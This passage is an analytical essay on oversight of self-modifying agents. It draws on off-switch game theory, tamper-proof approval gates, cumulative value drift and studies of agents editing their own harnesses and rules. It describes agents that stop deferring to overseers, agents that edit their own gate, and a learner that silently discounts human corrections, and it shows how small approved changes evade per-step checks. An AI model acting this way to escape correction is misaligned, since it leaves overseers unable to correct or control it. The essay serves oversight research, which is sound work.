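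Deferring is better than acting alone only while the error rate e is below 40 percent. The agent gets 4 by deferring when the error rate is 20 percent, but only 1 when it is 50 percent.

More generally, let p be the probability that the edit is good, and suppose it is at least one half. Acting alone is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better when e, the overseer's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the probability that the agent would be wrong to go ahead. An agent that is 99 percent sure the edit is good should defer only to an overseer who errs less than 1 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human can be irrational.

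An overseer may permit bad edits and forbid good ones at different rates. One who never permits a bad edit can forbid up to two thirds of the good ones before the agent would do better alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality.

Whether the agent defers depends on its own estimate of the guardian's error rate, judged by its current standards, rather than directly on the real rate. Suppose a guardian is right 95 percent of the time by the standards the agent held at the time of the appointment. If the agent's values have since shifted and it now disagrees with the guardian on 45 percent of edits, it will treat the guardian as wrong 45 percent of the time and act alone. Uncertainty makes an agent defer while it still shares most of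 its guardian's standards, but may stop doing so once their standards have diverged.

Learning can have the same effect without any change in values. An agent that begins 60 percent sure that such edits are good may become 95 percent sure after years of experience. At the start, it has good reason to consult an overseer with a 10 percent error rate, but later it has reason to ignore that overseer. *The Veto Variable* adds that the agent may also stop deferring if it can get the same information elsewhere.

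### When each side knows something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have a reason to act without the human's approval, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose an agent knows whether an edit wears off but can't tell whether it is thinking under stress. Its guardian can tell whether it is under stress but knows nothing about the edit. The table shows what the edit is worth in each of the four cases, which are equally likely.

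| | Agent calm | Agent under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Edit wears off | +10 | +5 |
| Edit is permanent | +2 | −20 |

In this example, the guardian and the agent are both rational and want the same thing. The guardian does best to permit the edit when the agent is calm, because the edit is then worth 6 on average, and to forbid it when the agent is under stress, because it is then worth −7.5. But if the agent knows that the edit wears off, it gets 7.5 by acting alone and only 5 by deferring to the guardian.

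*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* includes a proof that an agent can always defer to a guardian that sees everything the agent sees. But simpler measures meant to encourage deference may backfire. A client might therefore keep a guardian more useful by giving it the facts about each edit than by promising to respect its decisions.

The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further objections in "Off-Switching Not Guaranteed" (2025). His first is that an AI agent may not value learning. The off-switch result relies on the idea that free information can't make an agent's choices worse on average, which holds for agents that maximise expected value but not for all agents with other attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent drawn to long shots values any option at its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by the square root of the chance of getting at least that much. An ordinary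 agent would weight each improvement by the chance itself. If the overseer errs 38 percent of the time, the ordinary agent values deferring at 2.2 and acting alone at 2, so it defers. The agent that likes long shots values deferring at 5.31 and acting alone at 5.49, so it doesn't defer.

Neth also objects that an agent that values learning may still doubt that it will learn what people really want. A human might press the switch by mistake or out of a groundless fear. If the agent considers this likely enough, it learns very little from the press. Both objections show that uncertainty about goals doesn't guarantee deference, but not that an uncertain agent usually refuses to defer.

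### Where the guardian sits

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a gate that approves an agent's changes to itself only if they keep the agent useful and "teachable", meaning able to learn from later corrections. They argue that such a gate is "not self-stabilizing" if the agent can edit all of it. An agent that can edit the gate may change it in pursuit of its goals, as it may change other parts of itself.

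According to Wang and colleagues, the gate must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, protected by hardware or the system that runs the agent, or bound by the same test it applies to other changes. In the last case, the agent may propose a new gate, but the new gate must first pass the old gate's test for preserving teachability. This works only if the test is reliable. If the test approves harmful new gates 1 percent of the time, an agent that proposes 100 such gates has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved, and later changes then pass through the weaker gate.

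An agent may also stop learning from correction without touching the gate. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. Because it still performs well and carries out its updates, a guardian that looks only at behaviour would see nothing wrong.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives only weak evidence of this. They trained a small classifier on an artificial task, stopping one version at a fixed limit and letting another train more than twice as far. Accuracy on ordinary data was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. When both received the same batch of corrections, the version that had trained longer improved about 12 percent less on new cases of the same kind. But the improvements were only 0.0050 and 0.0044, and the variation around each figure was several times the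 difference between them. Neither version edited itself, and the researchers call the study a toy illustration.

A guardian outside the agent's control may not keep up with the agent. If the guardian stays the same, the agent will eventually propose changes that the guardian can't understand. If the guardian rewrites itself to keep pace, the limits on verifying supervisors that rewrite themselves apply to it too. One compromise is to keep the guardian's authority fixed and let its knowledge grow, for example by replacing its advisers while leaving the power to forbid an edit with the same office.

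### Two hundred small changes

Even a guardian that the agent can't remove or edit may fail if it approves changes one at a time. Suppose it permits any change that keeps at least 99 percent of the values the agent had just before that change. If the guardian applies this rule correctly every time, the agent may still lose half of its original values after 69 changes and keep only about 13 percent (0.99^200) after 200.

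This is the worst case, because every change removes something that never comes back. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel out, and 200 changes of 1 percent each typically move the agent about 14 percent from where it started. The greatest risk for the guardian is changes that all push the same way, as they will if the same temptation or customer is behind each request.

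The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander told a story about this in "Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes" (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. Then they offer him the same amount to take a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would still be extremely peaceful, so he accepts, and they make the same offer again.

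Gandhi might decide at the start to take five pills and refuse a sixth. But by the time he decides about the sixth, he has already taken five and cares slightly less about peace. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets.

Alexander suggested that Gandhi choose a limit in advance and bind himself to it, rather than refuse the first pill, which would do a lot of good and little harm. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. The friend is a guardian, and his usefulness depends on counting every pill taken since Gandhi was his original self. If he asked before each pill only whether it would make much difference to Gandhi as he was at that point, he would approve them all.

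The story assumes that Gandhi's judgement about the pills changes along with his values. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues explains why a perfectly rational Gandhi would behave differently. If he judged the whole series by his original values and foresaw that he would keep accepting pills, he would refuse the first one unless he had some way to stop later.

### Agents whose instructions keep changing

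*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar build-up in AI agents. It studied a system that repeatedly edits an agent's "harness", the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a language model. The model Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the agent's work and proposed edits. A fixed program then rejected any edit that caused the agent to fail a task it had solved before. The agent had two attempts at each task and passed if either succeeded.

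In one run, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, handling customer-service conversations for a telecoms company. Between the second and sixth rounds, the system approved five edits of the same type, each adding a reminder to the agent's instructions. The success rate rose from 89.5 percent to 100 percent in the fourth round, then slipped to 94.7 percent as the reminders began to conflict. A reviewing stage of the system flagged that all the edits had been of one type but approved a sixth, and the fixed program let it through. The success rate then fell 14 points in one round, to 80.7 percent. The system recovered by the ninth round after replacing the reminders with a different kind of edit.

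Allowing two attempts helps explain why the check missed the earlier damage. An agent that succeeds at a task 90 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of passing if it gets two independent attempts. If its success rate falls to 70 percent, it still passes 91 percent of the time. Several edits can each make the agent slightly less reliable without causing a visible failure, until one more edit makes many tasks fail together.

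The decline was worse on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search for information and use tools. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, a single harness's score fell from 73.8 percent after four rounds to 49.5 percent after fifteen. The researchers then let the system keep several versions of the harness, send each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and test each edit only on the tasks that version handled. The final score, 87.4 percent, was also the highest.

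Chen and colleagues measured every gain on the same tasks that the system used to improve the harness, so they don't know how well the edits would work on new tasks. One model edited the instructions of another, so this is only an approximate case of self-modification. Still, the best score was higher than the starting score in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, though some scores fell after their peak.

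### Rules that pass alone and fail together

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write rules for themselves. When an agent's work stalls or gets worse, the system notifies it, and the agent writes a rule to correct the problem. A gate outside the agent's control decides whether the rule becomes permanent. Where possible, the gate reruns up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions where the agent did at least something well. The rule must improve at least one failure by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and must not lower any measured score by 0.05 or more.

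They ran four language models on four sets of tasks, with and without the system, for 16 comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate rejected 383 of them after reruns, and 211 of those (55 percent) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged a protected case. An agent that judged each rule only by whether it solved the problem at hand would have kept all 211. Since the gate checked at most two protected cases at a time, it probably missed other damage.

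This is good evidence for a guardian that looks beyond the immediate request, but the approved rules sometimes did harm in combination. AppWorld is a set of long tasks that agents carry out through software applications. In the first quarter of these tasks, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.017 higher with the system than without it. The advantage shrank each quarter, and in the last quarter the agent scored 0.016 lower with the system. Meanwhile, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70.

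If the extra 57 rules contributed equally, each lowered the score by about 0.0006. That is less than an eightieth of the drop the gate was set to detect, so no reasonable number of reruns would have revealed the harm from a single rule. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have contradicted one another or competed for the model's attention, but they couldn't tell which.

The system's designers had expected rules to interact, so they included a second check that reran stored cases with all the active rules in force. This check also missed the decline. It covered only cases the system had stored because something went wrong, and it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, while the decline was a smaller loss spread over many tasks. The stored cases may also not have reproduced the conditions in which the agent had to find the right rule among seventy.

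Accumulation doesn't always cause harm. Tayebati and colleagues had quarter-by-quarter figures for five combinations of model and task set, and the system's advantage tended to grow in three of them and shrink in two. Agents with the system had higher average scores in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. The study didn't include a version in which agents kept every rule they wrote, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Tayebati and colleagues also assumed that the agents weren't trying to get around the gate. Running the agents with the system cost 1.72 times as much as running them without it, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

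Both studies measured how well agents performed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about value drift. A failed task is easier to detect than a weakened affection. If guardians with automatic scoring missed the combined effect of six reminders or seventy rules, guardians of human minds will probably find the combined effect of many edits at least as hard to notice.

### A fixed baseline and its price

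A guardian can catch gradual change by comparing each new version of the agent with the original instead of with the previous version. Suppose each version changes 1 percent of the previous version's values, and the guardian can't detect differences smaller than 5 percent. It would never notice a change by comparing consecutive versions, but if it compared each version with the original, it would notice on the sixth change, when only 94 percent of the original values remained.

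*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the risk before and after each update with the same evaluator and in the same test environment. If r₀ is the risk at the start and r₂₀₀ the risk after 200 updates, the 200 measured changes then add up to exactly r₂₀₀ − r₀. A guardian can therefore keep a running total and set a limit for it. If the evaluator changes along with the agent, the total no longer has a clear meaning, because each measurement uses a different scale.

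Tayebati and colleagues' second check already compared stored cases with their original scores, so a fixed baseline isn't enough by itself. The guardian also has to test a representative range of situations and average the results. A limit of 0.05 per case won't catch a loss of 0.016, but an average over several hundred cases can.

The main drawback of a fixed baseline is that it also prevents legitimate growth. Someone who appointed a guardian at 18 might be stuck with an 18-year-old's idea of a good life. If the guardian allows a total drift of 10 percent, the client can make ten changes of 1 percent and then no more, however long they live. Wright's Orpheus is the extreme case, since his values are permanently fixed.

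*HarnessX* provides some evidence of this drawback. Its rule was that no edit could make the agent fail a task it had solved before. Under that rule, the single harness for GAIA never got above its starting score, because edits that fixed some tasks made the agent do worse on others. The system did improve when it kept several versions of the harness. A person who exists as software could likewise let one copy change in a way that another copy would reject. But each copy would then have its own baseline, and the original might not recognise any of the remaining copies as the same person.

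A guardian can also update the baseline periodically. If it allows a drift of 10 percent each time before adopting the new version as the standard, the agent keeps 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, of its original values after 20 updates. This is roughly the same loss as 200 changes of 1 percent. Updating the baseline still helps, because a 10 percent change is large enough for the guardian to see and argue about, whereas a 1 percent change may escape notice. Gong and colleagues suggest using overlapping versions of an evaluator when the standard has to change. The guardian could judge the same edits by both the old and the new baseline, and look closely at any edit where the results differ.

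The baseline also needn't cover everything. A guardian could allow changes in ability or taste and protect only a few commitments, such as concern for other people. Wang and colleagues' proposal is narrower still. It protects the agent's capacity to learn from correction and lets most of its other traits change. They accept that this will reduce performance somewhat, and compare the loss to the distance a driver leaves for braking. The agent could still drift far from its original values, but someone could bring it back. The guardian would have to notice the drift in time and would still need some record of what the appointing self wanted.
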